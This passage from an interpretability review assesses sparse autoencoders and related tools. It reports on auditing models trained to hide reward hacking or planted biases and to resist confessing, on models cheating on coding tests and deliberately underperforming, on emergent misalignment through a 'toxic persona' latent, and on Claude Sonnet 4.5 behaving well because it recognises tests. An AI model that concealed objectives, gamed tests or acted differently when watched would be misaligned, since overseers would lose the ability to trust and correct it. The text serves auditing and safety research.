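Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to find a related circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Haiku names the sport Michael Jordan plays but declines to answer when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. According to the graphs, "can't answer" latents are active by default when a user asks a question, and latents for known names and known answers suppress them, which allows Haiku to respond. Activating the known-answer latents on the Batkin question made Haiku answer that he plays chess.

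This suggests that some hallucinations may occur when a model recognises a name well enough to switch off its default refusal but cannot supply the correct fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Haiku named a famous paper that he did not write. The explanation is plausible, but it is based on a few prompts and has not been independently confirmed.

### Why DeepMind counts this as a discovery

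Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists these latents, along with planning in poems, among the unexpected discoveries made with dictionaries. It gives two reasons for valuing the result.

The search for these latents "made no reference to refusing to answer". The researchers selected latents by whether the model knew facts about a name, and only then found that the latents changed refusals. Searching directly for a direction that disrupts refusals would show little, because there are many ways to find one. The researchers take their result as a sign of a non-trivial connection between recognising a name and refusing to answer.

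However, the published search used labels for known and unknown names, and anyone with those labels could have trained a probe. Whether the dictionary deserves credit therefore depends on how the researchers came to suspect that such a representation existed. In DeepMind's simplified account, they were using SAEs to study hallucinations and "stumbled across" the latents. If so, they used the dictionary to find an explanation they had not been looking for, although they were already studying the behaviour it explains.

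The other reason is that Google DeepMind values this case more as evidence that SAEs help with exploration than for what it shows about hallucination. The team thinks that most facts about today's models are not directly useful for making future systems safe, and that studying them mainly shows which research methods succeed. But it also says that a claim about methods needs a comparison with baselines. Ferrando and colleagues compared their steering with random latents and random directions, which shows that the latents are special but not that an SAE was the best way to find them.

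### Does the model rely on these latents?

*Does the Model Use the Feature?* (Che and Li, 2026) repeated the steering experiment on 400 questions about unknown names. Steering raised the share that Gemma 2 2B declined to answer from 33% to 79%. Che and Li then tested whether the unknown-name latent matters at strengths that occur naturally, changing it only at the last token of the name. Setting it near the top of its normal range raised refusals by 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it to the strength reached in the original steering, which is higher than on any unedited prompt, raised them by 12 points. Much of the original effect therefore seems to come from changing the later tokens as well.

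They also paired questions about known and unknown names. Gemma declined 28 points more often when the name was unknown, and Llama 3.1 8B declined 45 points more often. The researchers copied a latent's strength from one question in each pair to the other and measured how much of this gap they could reproduce or remove. They did the same with a difference in means between unknown and known names:

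| What they copied | Gap reproduced in known-name questions | Gap removed from unknown-name questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown-name latent, Gemma | 12% | 7% |
| Known-name latent, Gemma | 5% | 20% |
| Difference in means, Gemma | 27% | 61% |
| Difference in means, Llama | 89% | 7% |

Neither latent had any effect clearly different from zero. The difference in means had larger effects, so Gemma and Llama do seem to represent familiarity in a way that affects refusals. But the two latents capture little of that representation. They may be fragments of a larger structure, like the latents for character counts, though nobody has tested this.

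The known-name latent also failed a test of factual recall. Gemma answers more accurately about a game when the question calls it "Battlefield Play4Free" than when it uses the abbreviation "BFP4F". Across 500 such pairs, using the common name raised accuracy by 11 points. Copying the whole activation from the common name to the rare one recovered almost all of that gain, but copying only the latent's strength recovered none of it.

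These tests changed one token at one layer, so they could miss a mechanism spread across many tokens and layers. Che and Li also tested a separate direction for refusing instructions. Removing it at one token lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it at every layer and token lowered them by 45. The weight edit by Ferrando and colleagues also acted throughout the model, which may be why it had a large effect. The two studies are compatible if the unknown-name direction affects refusals but its value at the name's last token carries little of the information.

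### Predicting wrong answers in newer models

A model can recognise a name without knowing the answer. To predict wrong answers, Ferrando and colleagues searched for other latents at a token just before the chat model's reply. The best one in an earlier model, Gemma 2B, fires on text about undisclosed or uncertain information. With refusals excluded, it separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.73.

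Tests on newer models have mostly used probes instead. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, collected 1,200 real Polish people and cities and 240 invented ones. He trained linear probes on activations at the end of a question, before the model had written anything, to tell real names from invented ones. He then tested whether the probes' scores also predicted wrong answers about real names. For comparison, he used semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. These are the AUROCs for the largest model tested in each family:

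| Model | Probe: real or invented name | Probe: wrong or right answer | Semantic entropy: wrong or right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.76 |

The probes detected real names well in every model, but their success at predicting errors varied. The error-prediction figure for Qwen3 is rough, because the model was mostly right about only 7 of 240 names. The figure for Gemma 4 is misleading, because Gemma mostly refused to answer about unfamiliar names and the judge usually counted refusals as correct. An earlier study, *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?* (2026), likewise separates familiarity with a name from the reliability of the answer. This distinction fits the account of hallucination in Haiku, in which a familiar name lets the model answer even when it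 lacks the relevant fact.

Gemma 4 was the only one of the four models that declined to answer. It refused 52% to 64% of the time for real people but only 3% for cities. The other three gave 1,600 answers each and never refused, although their activations also distinguished real names from invented ones. A model can therefore represent familiarity without that affecting whether it answers. Haiku's default refusal probably results from how Anthropic trained it and isn't common to all models.

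Brzezinka also steered Gemma 4 with the difference in mean activations between known and unfamiliar athletes. Steering in one direction raised refusals on known athletes from 24% to 100%. Steering in the other direction cut refusals on unfamiliar athletes from 73% to zero, and the model made up biographies. The steering vectors were about 39% and 13% of the activation's length, much smaller than in the SAE experiment, though he applied them at every token. Each group had only 42 athletes, and he used the same athletes to find the direction and to test it.

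No study cited here compares how well a probe and the known-name latents predict hallucinations in the same newer model. Che and Li cite work on a Qwen model in which steering a single latent did not make the model's confidence more accurate, and removing several latents increased hallucinations. Other SAE latents may work better as detectors. *HalluSAE* (2026) reports that 100 latents detect hallucinations better than methods that use raw activations. *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) found that latents worked better than raw activations when a detector could use only a few dimensions, but the two did about equally well when it could use many. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) gives a reason to doubt good scores for either type of detector unless the test data differ from the training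 data.

### What a probe could have found

Part of the discovery was already known. In 2023, Slobodkin and colleagues found that a model's activations encode whether a question is answerable before it responds. In 2024, Gottesman and Geva trained probes on the activations for a name and predicted how accurately a model would answer questions about it. Ferrando and colleagues cite Gottesman and Geva, and add evidence that a single latent can cover four unrelated kinds of names and that its direction affects whether a chat model declines to answer.

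The difference in means would have been an easier way to find a familiarity direction. It also provided the independent check, because the direction it gave changed refusals in Gemma 2, Llama and Gemma 4. Researchers therefore no longer need the dictionary to study the link between familiarity and refusals, although it led them to that link.

The general finding has held up across several model families and kinds of names, and across some changes of language. Probes trained on Polish questions kept at least 96% of their AUROC when Brzezinka translated the questions into English and left the names unchanged. When he also tested them on new names, the Bielik probes did nearly as well, but the Gemma 4 probes kept only 74% to 93%. The claim about Gemma's two individual latents has weaker support. They detect known and unknown names on new examples, but have not been shown to control refusals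 at their natural activation strengths.

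## Planted objectives, harmful personas and pre-release audits

Researchers who study how a model writes poems or does addition have no answer key, so they have to judge whether they have discovered anything. An audit can provide one. If one group trains a hidden goal into a model and another group has to find it, the first group knows whether the second has succeeded. Developers also use dictionaries to look for the cause of bad behaviour they have already noticed, and to examine new models before release, when nobody knows what there is to find.

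### A model with a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran an audit of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue reward hacking, or exploiting flaws in a scoring system to get high scores without doing what its designers wanted. The training material included documents describing the behaviour, and further training taught the model to conceal its objective. Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that some of the teams used SAEs to identify the behaviour and trace it to the training data.

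Google DeepMind counts extracting a hidden goal among the discoveries that show what SAEs are good for. It is a stronger example than most, because the teams did not know the answer in advance and other people could check it. But the goal could also be found without the SAE. Marks later said that semantic search, which retrieves texts by meaning rather than exact wording, was a good baseline in the audit. He thought less of interpretability in general as a result, because other methods had made training data easier to understand than he had realised.

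Semantic search requires access to the training data. That data contains documents about a planted objective, but it might not contain any about a goal the model picked up by accident. Outside auditors usually can't see a company's training data or a model's activations, so neither semantic search nor an SAE would help them much. The audit also involved only four teams, so differences in their results could come from skill or luck as much as from their tools.

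### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

People can't repeat an audit once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Marks and colleagues built a benchmark in which a language model does the auditing. They trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia's interests in discussions of policy. They planted each behaviour using either example conversations or documents describing it, and used two methods to train the models not to confess. Combining the behaviours and methods produced 56 models.

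The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the target model and use one extra tool, and it ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess matched the planted behaviour. With chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised the success rate to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three used another language model to write many varied prompts for the target, and none used the target's activations.

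The SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the target and listed the most active latents at each token, leaving out tokens where the latents had no common theme. It gave little benefit on any type of target. In one case it did help. The target was a model that expresses scepticism about specific laws regulating AI, and the SAE listed latents for AI governance and criticism of government. These led the investigator to ask about AI policy until the bias showed:

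| Tool added to chat | Runs that found the bias, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| None | 1 |
| SAE | 8 |
| Activation oracle (a model trained to answer questions about activations) | 14 |
| Prompts written by another model, two versions | 15 each |

Even here the SAE performed worse than every other tool in the table. The target was also one of 12 models the researchers had used while developing their tools, so the result may overstate how well all of the tools work.

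The investigator is partly to blame. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test results. The SAE listed a latent for the input and output formats used in programming contests, which is a good clue, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. A human expert might have done better. But the investigator can't be the whole explanation, because the same investigator used activation oracles, which were among the best of the tools that use activations.

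Giving the investigator more information sometimes lowered the success rate. On models with the stronger of the two kinds of training against confession, tools that use activations lowered it by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points on average. Sheshadri and colleagues found that noisy tools can distract the investigator from questions that would have worked.

The benchmark is the best direct test of SAEs as auditing tools, and they did badly on it. But planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that develop naturally, and prompting isn't always enough. In another auditing game, run by Taylor and colleagues, people with only black-box access couldn't identify models that were deliberately underperforming. As Sheshadri and colleagues describe it, their SAE tool also showed which latents were active in the target, not which had changed during training. OpenAI's researchers had compared latents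 before and after training the year before.

### The "toxic persona" latent

Betley and colleagues had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o on code with security flaws made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect they call emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues produced the same effect with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about cars suggested robbing a bank. Nobody had a good explanation of why such narrow training had such broad effects.

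The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o's base model. They ran 44 test questions through GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and ranked every latent by how much its average strength had increased. They then strengthened each of the top 1,000 latents in the original model and looked for those that made it give malicious answers without making more than 10% of its answers incoherent.

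Here is an example with invented numbers, for a model fine-tuned on bad advice about cars, that shows why the second step is needed:

| Latent | Strength before | Strength after | Increase | Malicious answers when turned up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| numbered lists | 0.40 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0% |
| car repair | 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 1% |
| villains in fiction | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 40% |

The latent that increases most may reflect only the format or subject of the training data. Steering identifies the third latent as the one that affects the behaviour.

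In the real study, ten latents controlled the behaviour most strongly. The strongest was latent 10, so numbered because it ranked tenth by increase in activation. In pretraining text it activates on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chats it activates on prompts that ask the model to play a character without the usual limits. Its AUROC was 0.96 for separating such prompts from harmless ones and 0.93 for separating them from jailbreaks that don't use a character. Turning it up made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and turning it down suppressed them in the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Several of the other nine activate on sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

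The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, and that fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, who also behave badly in other ways. In one experiment that directly supports this, they turned up latent 10 in the original model and changed nothing else. The model's loss fell on every bad-advice dataset and rose on almost all the good-advice ones, which helps explain why fine-tuning on bad advice would strengthen that direction.

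Evidence from a different model also supports the explanation without depending on the SAE. The researchers trained versions of o3-mini, which writes out its reasoning, by rewarding incorrect answers. In their reasoning, these versions sometimes mentioned taking on another character, such as a "bad boy persona". Someone could therefore have thought of the same explanation just by reading the reasoning.

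### Detecting the problem early

The change in latent 10 perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others in the main comparison. The researchers had ranked the latents using nine of those misaligned models, so this result is less informative than three later ones.

In the first, they mixed good and bad training data. Latent 10 became noticeably more active when only 5% of the data was bad, while the test for malicious answers still gave a score of zero. Malicious answers did not appear until bad data reached 25% for health advice and 75% for code.

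They also fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating on programming tasks. This model also scored zero on the main test, but latent 10 was more active in it than in a version trained on honest solutions. In other tests, the cheating model was more deceptive and more likely to remove safety checks.

The third result came from fine-tuning on data written by people. With some of these datasets, including harmless ones, the model gave malicious answers along with many incoherent ones, but latent 10 was not very active. The researchers concluded that this was probably a different problem. Counting only malicious answers would not have distinguished the two.

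Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew what behaviour to explain, could reproduce it at will and had questions that brought it out. To test how much this helped, they ranked the latents again using only examples from the fine-tuning data. Latent 10 came 58th, and the three main sarcasm latents were also in the top 100 out of 2.1 million. An auditor who read the labels of the top 100 would have seen all four, but without the test questions, the auditor could not have used steering to find out which of them mattered.

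Other researchers have found similar latents. *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* (2025) describes work that began independently in an Anthropic fellowship programme and stopped when OpenAI's results came out. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) compared four open models before and after fine-tuning and found that latents for jailbreak characters, sarcasm, deception and manipulation were more active afterwards. Steering with single latents made well-behaved models give malicious answers up to 62% of the time and brought misaligned models close to normal. They also linked the latents to web documents about villains and domination. This fits OpenAI's explanation, although retraining a model without those documents would be a stronger test.

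OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* covers the latents that weakened after fine-tuning on bad advice. Several relate to the character of a helpful assistant, and steering them affected whether the model behaved well. The discovery therefore seems to hold beyond one latent in one model.

### What an average difference finds

Around the same time as the OpenAI study, Soligo and colleagues looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in a smaller model, without using an SAE. They subtracted the model's mean activation on acceptable answers from its mean activation on malicious ones. Adding the resulting direction to a well-behaved model made it misbehave, and removing it from several misaligned models made them behave better.

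*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that one model gave malicious answers 17% of the time. Removing the direction at every layer lowered this to 0.25%, and removing it at one layer lowered it to 4%. Models trained on different kinds of bad data had similar directions, with a cosine similarity above 0.8 in all but four layers.

Averaging therefore recovered the main practical result, a single direction that controls the behaviour across many models. The method required answers that someone had sorted into malicious and acceptable, but no dictionary. It is unknown whether this direction is the same as latent 10's, because the two studies used different models.

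The direction comes with no explanation of what it represents. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) computes a similar one from 50 pairs of answers and warns that it may also encode differences in content or style. Latent 10 and the sarcasm latents suggested a cause, because researchers could read the texts that activate them. The latents also separated kinds of misbehaviour. Turning up latent 10 made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts but not make more factual errors, while turning up one of the sarcasm latents increased factual errors. Soligo and colleagues could also find directions for specific kinds of misbehaviour, but they had to choose the kinds first.

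A researcher could also try to interpret the average difference by searching pretraining text for the passages whose activations align most strongly with it. If that search returned villains and sarcastic advice, the dictionary would have saved time without being necessary. Wang and colleagues say they made faster progress with SAEs than with simpler methods. This experienced team's judgement deserves some weight, but it isn't a measured comparison.

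Controlling a behaviour is also different from explaining how training produced it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that removing a small set of directions from a model's activations abolishes the misalignment, but removing the same directions from the gradient, which determines how training changes the weights, does not. The model can apparently learn to misbehave through changes elsewhere. This is a reason for caution about both the latents and the average differences, since steering tests only whether they control the behaviour.

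### Evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In 2025 Anthropic used dictionaries in its pre-release safety assessment of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of bad behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests was 0%. According to Google DeepMind, this was because Sonnet had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them.

Anthropic's researchers compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's latents at different stages of training. According to *Tim Hua's Shortform*, latents related to evaluations, including one for AI safety, became active more often during post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* adds that some of them were active on a series of emails designed to tempt the model into blackmail. When the researchers suppressed these latents, Sonnet became much less likely to mention being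 tested and, in some cases, more likely to behave badly.

A simpler method worked better than SAEs, despite the years of work that had gone into them. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda describes taking two prompts, such as "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracting the activations on one from those on the other. Google DeepMind reports that a vector from a single such pair was the researchers' best method. Subtracting it from Sonnet's activations raised the rate of bad behaviour from 0% to roughly 8%, which revealed problems that the original tests had missed.

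The result fits the pattern from the steering benchmarks. Once the researchers knew they wanted to reduce awareness of being tested, they could write two prompts that differed in that respect and no longer needed a dictionary. This result is from one comparison on one model, but it concerned a problem Anthropic needed to solve.

The dictionary's contribution was to show that these representations had grown during training. This was only partly new information, because Sonnet sometimes said it thought it was being tested. Measuring the vector from the two prompts at each stage of training would also have shown whether awareness of tests had increased, but not which other concepts had changed with it.

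Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, which reports the company's tests of the model, also describes how researchers used the latents to predict when Sonnet would mention being tested and when it would misbehave. The predictions were better than chance but explained only a small part of the variation. They were weaker still when the researchers used only the text of the prompt. The prompt-only results are better evidence that the latents influence behaviour, because a latent that is active before the response can't simply reflect what the model has written.

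Anthropic's researchers don't know the mechanism, and point out that it need not involve deliberate deception, since recognising a test might simply remind the model of its ethical principles. In all their attempts to suppress awareness of being tested, Sonnet still behaved at least about as well as earlier Claude models. They recommend examining a model's activations as a standard part of safety testing before release, using both methods that need labelled data and methods that don't.

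### How laboratories use dictionaries in 2026

Anthropic still uses SAEs in its audits. *White-Box Interpretability*, an unofficial summary of the 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an SAE trained on activations from about two thirds of the way through the model. The researchers estimate which latents most affect an output, and the latents' labels include "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". *Section 4b*, from the same summary, describes an automated system that regularly samples training transcripts and monitors them using latents for concepts such as deception, reward hacking and distress.

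The monitoring system detects concepts people named in advance, which is the kind of task where SAEs lost to probes. A dictionary still has a practical advantage because it can cover many concepts without a labelled dataset for each.

At OpenAI, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025) continued the work on emergent misalignment in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, using latents to investigate individual bad answers. Google DeepMind has kept releasing dictionaries for its open models, though its team now recommends starting with the simplest method and moving to a more complex one only if it fails. All three companies therefore still make or use dictionaries, but no longer treat them as the default way to study a model.

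### Turning activations into text

The newest competitors to dictionaries translate activations into ordinary language. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. The researchers write a prompt containing placeholder words and a question, then insert the suitably scaled activations at the placeholders. They train the oracle on tasks with known answers, such as identifying nearby words or answering questions about instructions that only the other model received. An auditor can then ask about anything, including subjects for which no latent exists.

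An earlier method, LatentQA, also trains a model on activations paired with questions and answers. Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders, from 2026, are closer to SAEs because one model describes an activation in words and another tries to rebuild the activation from the description. An SAE also describes and rebuilds an activation, but it uses a short list of active latents instead of words.

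These methods spare the auditor from interpreting a list of latents, which was one of the difficulties in the benchmark by Sheshadri and colleagues. But a fluent answer can be wrong in ways that are hard to notice. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the reader model may reconstruct the prompt from the activations and then work out an explanation for itself. If the activations came from the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the reader model could recover the prompt and answer that the other model is thinking about Texas, even if that model had used a memorised link from Dallas to Austin. An attribution graph at least distinguishes that direct link from a route through Texas.

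More training doesn't necessarily fix this. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that an oracle trained further on activations from the kind of model it is supposed to audit can lose the ability to read particular concepts. An SAE can also lack a latent for an important concept, but its reconstruction error gives some warning that information is missing, which an oracle's full-sentence answers do not.

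Another recent method, the Jacobian lens, needs neither a dictionary nor a second language model. Like the logit lens, it reads off the words that a middle-layer activation favours, but it first estimates how the activation would affect the last layer:

word scores = W J h

Here h is the middle activation, and J is a matrix that describes how the final activation changes, on average, when h changes slightly. W turns a final activation into a score for each word. If J leaves h unchanged, the result is the ordinary logit lens. The output is a list of words, so the method may be less useful for ideas that no single word expresses.

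*How to train your model organism* (2026) tested this lens on medical models with a planted gender or racial bias. The results depended on how the researchers had made the models. The lens revealed less about gender bias in models that had kept more of their general chat ability, and more about racial bias in models that were more accurate on medical questions. How often a model put its bias into words was the simplest predictor of whether an auditor with only black-box tools would succeed, with a correlation of 0.79, but the models that matter most are the least likely to say what they are doing. A ranking of auditing tools may therefore change with the models used to test them.

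## Random dictionaries, untrained networks and changed seeds

In most of the cases so far, someone read the texts that activate a latent, labeled it and used the label in an explanation. This assumes that a readable latent reflects something the model has learned. Researchers have tested the assumption by making parts of the dictionary random, training dictionaries on untrained networks, and retraining the same dictionary from a different random seed.

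### Looking for features that are known in advance

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (February 2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew. The features were 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, and each activation combined about 20 of them. They then trained four SAE designs with 3,200 latents and about 20 active at a time, so every dictionary had the right size and sparsity. To measure recovery, they compared each true feature with the latent closest to it in direction.

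In the more realistic version of the data, some features were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, nearly all of them very common. When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9%. BatchTopK, a variant that sets the number of active latents per batch of tokens instead of per token, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features but still explained about 67% of the variance.

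The artificial data may be harder than real activations in one respect, because its 20 active features share 100 dimensions, while the 160 active latents in the main experiment on Gemma 2 2B share 2,304. But the artificial features occur independently of one another, and Korznikov and colleagues expect realistic correlations to make recovery harder. The experiment still shows that an SAE can reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them.

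### Dictionaries with random parts

Nobody knows the true features of a real model, so the team compared ordinary SAEs with SAEs that could learn only part of what they normally learn. They built three such baselines:

| Baseline | What stays random | What training can still change |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | The direction of every latent | When each latent is active, and how strongly |
| Soft-frozen decoder | Most of each direction, which must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start | The rest of the direction, and when the latent is active |
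| Frozen encoder | The pattern in the activation that each latent responds to | Each latent's threshold and direction |

The idea for the soft-frozen decoder came from watching an SAE train. After 5% of training, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, but most of its latents still pointed close to their initial directions.

The team reports that the baselines nearly match fully trained SAEs on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), sparse probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing (0.73 against 0.72). The interpretability score is the accuracy of the latents' labels in a detection test, and the probing score is that of a classifier that uses a single latent. To test causal editing, the researchers copy some latents from "Tokyo" to "Paris", for instance, and check whether the model now places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language.

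These headline scores don't all belong to the same baseline. Here are the results for BatchTopK SAEs on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B:

| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
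| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder. The probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does much worse at editing. The frozen decoder's directions aren't entirely arbitrary, because the team drew them to match the overall spread of real activations.

The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than its name suggests. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, with a typical similarity of about 0.02. A latent that keeps a similarity of 0.8 with its random start can therefore still reach a similarity of about 0.6 with a feature, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has almost no chance of lying within reach of any latent. That is right for a close match, but a latent can be useful without one. When they raised the minimum similarity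 to 0.95, which leaves room for a similarity of about 0.3 with a feature, the editing score fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the probing score from 0.659 to 0.637. These drops are small, so the objection weakens their result but doesn't overturn it.

The editing scores need a different correction. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5. Measured from that baseline, the frozen decoder's 0.554 is far below 0.720. On a later layer of Gemma and on Llama 3 8B, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so those comparisons are weak evidence about any dictionary.

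Across the models, layers and designs with repeated runs, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, probed better in 21 and edited better in 20. "Match" is therefore too strong, but this does little to help the defense of SAEs, because the partly random dictionaries also looked interpretable. The soft-frozen BatchTopK SAE had an interpretability score of 0.88, which on its own would have suggested an excellent dictionary. Even with a frozen encoder, about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. Some latents in the partly random dictionaries seemed to stand for deadlines and future events, or for words about kindness.

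Dictionary size helps to explain this, because among 73,728 latents a few will line up with almost any concept by chance, and sparse probing picks those few. Training only half of the dictionary may also be enough to make its latents interpretable. When the decoder is frozen, training still determines which texts activate each latent, and the latent's label is based on those texts.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded in an earlier abstract that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". Its abstract on the ICML 2026 site makes the narrower claim that current metrics can't establish that an SAE has learned meaningful features, which the experiments support much better. The experiments didn't include transcoders or crosscoders, which produced most of the findings about Claude 3.5 Haiku.

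### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a study in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon's brain and found apparent activity, because they had not corrected for the number of comparisons they made. The paper argues that researchers should treat an interpretation of a model as a statistical claim about causes. It also argues that interpretability has a deeper problem than the salmon study, because a record of a model's computation can be compatible with several explanations.

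For SAEs, the closest equivalent of the dead salmon is a network with random weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of similar size. A language model labelled 100 latents from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels by fuzzing, the test with marked tokens. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped across layers. Scores fell to near chance only in a control that gave each token a new random representation every time it appeared.

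Bricken and colleagues made a similar check in 2023 with one-layer models, and their automatic scores did separate trained models from random ones. That is compatible with the results of Heap and colleagues, who also found fairly low scores for random versions of their smallest models, with the gap between trained and random models narrowing as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues had also found that SAEs recover much more from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suspect that language is different because its concepts are already rare and tied to particular words.

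One reason why a random network can have readable latents is that it doesn't destroy structure that is already in the text. Suppose an input is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most of the strengths in z are zero. If a layer multiplies the input by a random matrix W, the result is

Wx = (WD)z

The directions change from D to WD, but the strengths stay the same, and an SAE can still find them. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues found some evidence that random layers preserve this sparse structure and some evidence that the layers add to it, but couldn't determine which effect matters more.

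If this explanation is right, latents from a random network should mostly track individual tokens. To test this, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using an entropy score like the one Harrasse and colleagues used for languages. The average score rose in later layers of trained models, as it should if those layers represent more abstract things, but in random models it was generally lower and didn't rise. So the dictionaries differed in a way the standard scores didn't show. Heap and colleagues explicitly don't claim that SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models.

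Other measures do distinguish trained networks from untrained ones. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) compared SAEs for a small trained model and its untrained copy by how unevenly their dictionary directions are arranged. The trained model's SAEs were more uneven in all ten layers, though this is only one pair of models. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) looks for features in a model's raw dimensions, without an SAE. It found none of the 175 features it searched for in untrained versions of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3, and 11 in an untrained Mistral model. So a method that looks for readable features will not necessarily find them in a random network.

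### The same dictionary trained twice

The random seed sets an SAE's initial weights. If SAEs found a model's true features, two seeds should produce roughly the same dictionary. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents each on one layer of Pythia 160M, using the same data in the same order. They paired latents across the two SAEs to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder weights both matched it to the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

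Only 42% of latents met that test. For an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. Even with nine seeds, about 35% of an SAE's latents appeared in none of the other SAEs. Agreement between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. It was also higher for SAEs with the older sparsity penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of small dictionaries for GPT-2 had found that over 90% of latents were shared.

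Some of the unshared latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting its activity. Its closest available partner in the other SAE responded to fragments of longer words. A researcher with only the other SAE would not have found this latent or had any sign that it was missing.

Paulo and Belrose also learned from DeepMind's team that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed. Agreement between these SAEs therefore doesn't show that a finding would hold with a different seed, and many of the studies in earlier sections used Gemma Scope.

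Different latents can still describe the same part of a model. For example, three latents in one dictionary could point along (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and three in another along (⅔, ⅔, −⅓), (−⅓, ⅔, ⅔) and (⅔, −⅓, ⅔). Both sets span the same three-dimensional space, but the best pairing gives each pair a similarity of 0.67, just under the threshold, so none of the six would count as shared.

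Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report something like this in practice. Latents that recur across seeds carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text. The other latents have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface patterns, but together they reflect small groups of dimensions that recur. This fits what Bhalla and colleagues found for curves such as temperature, where single latents varied between SAEs but the overall shape was more consistent.

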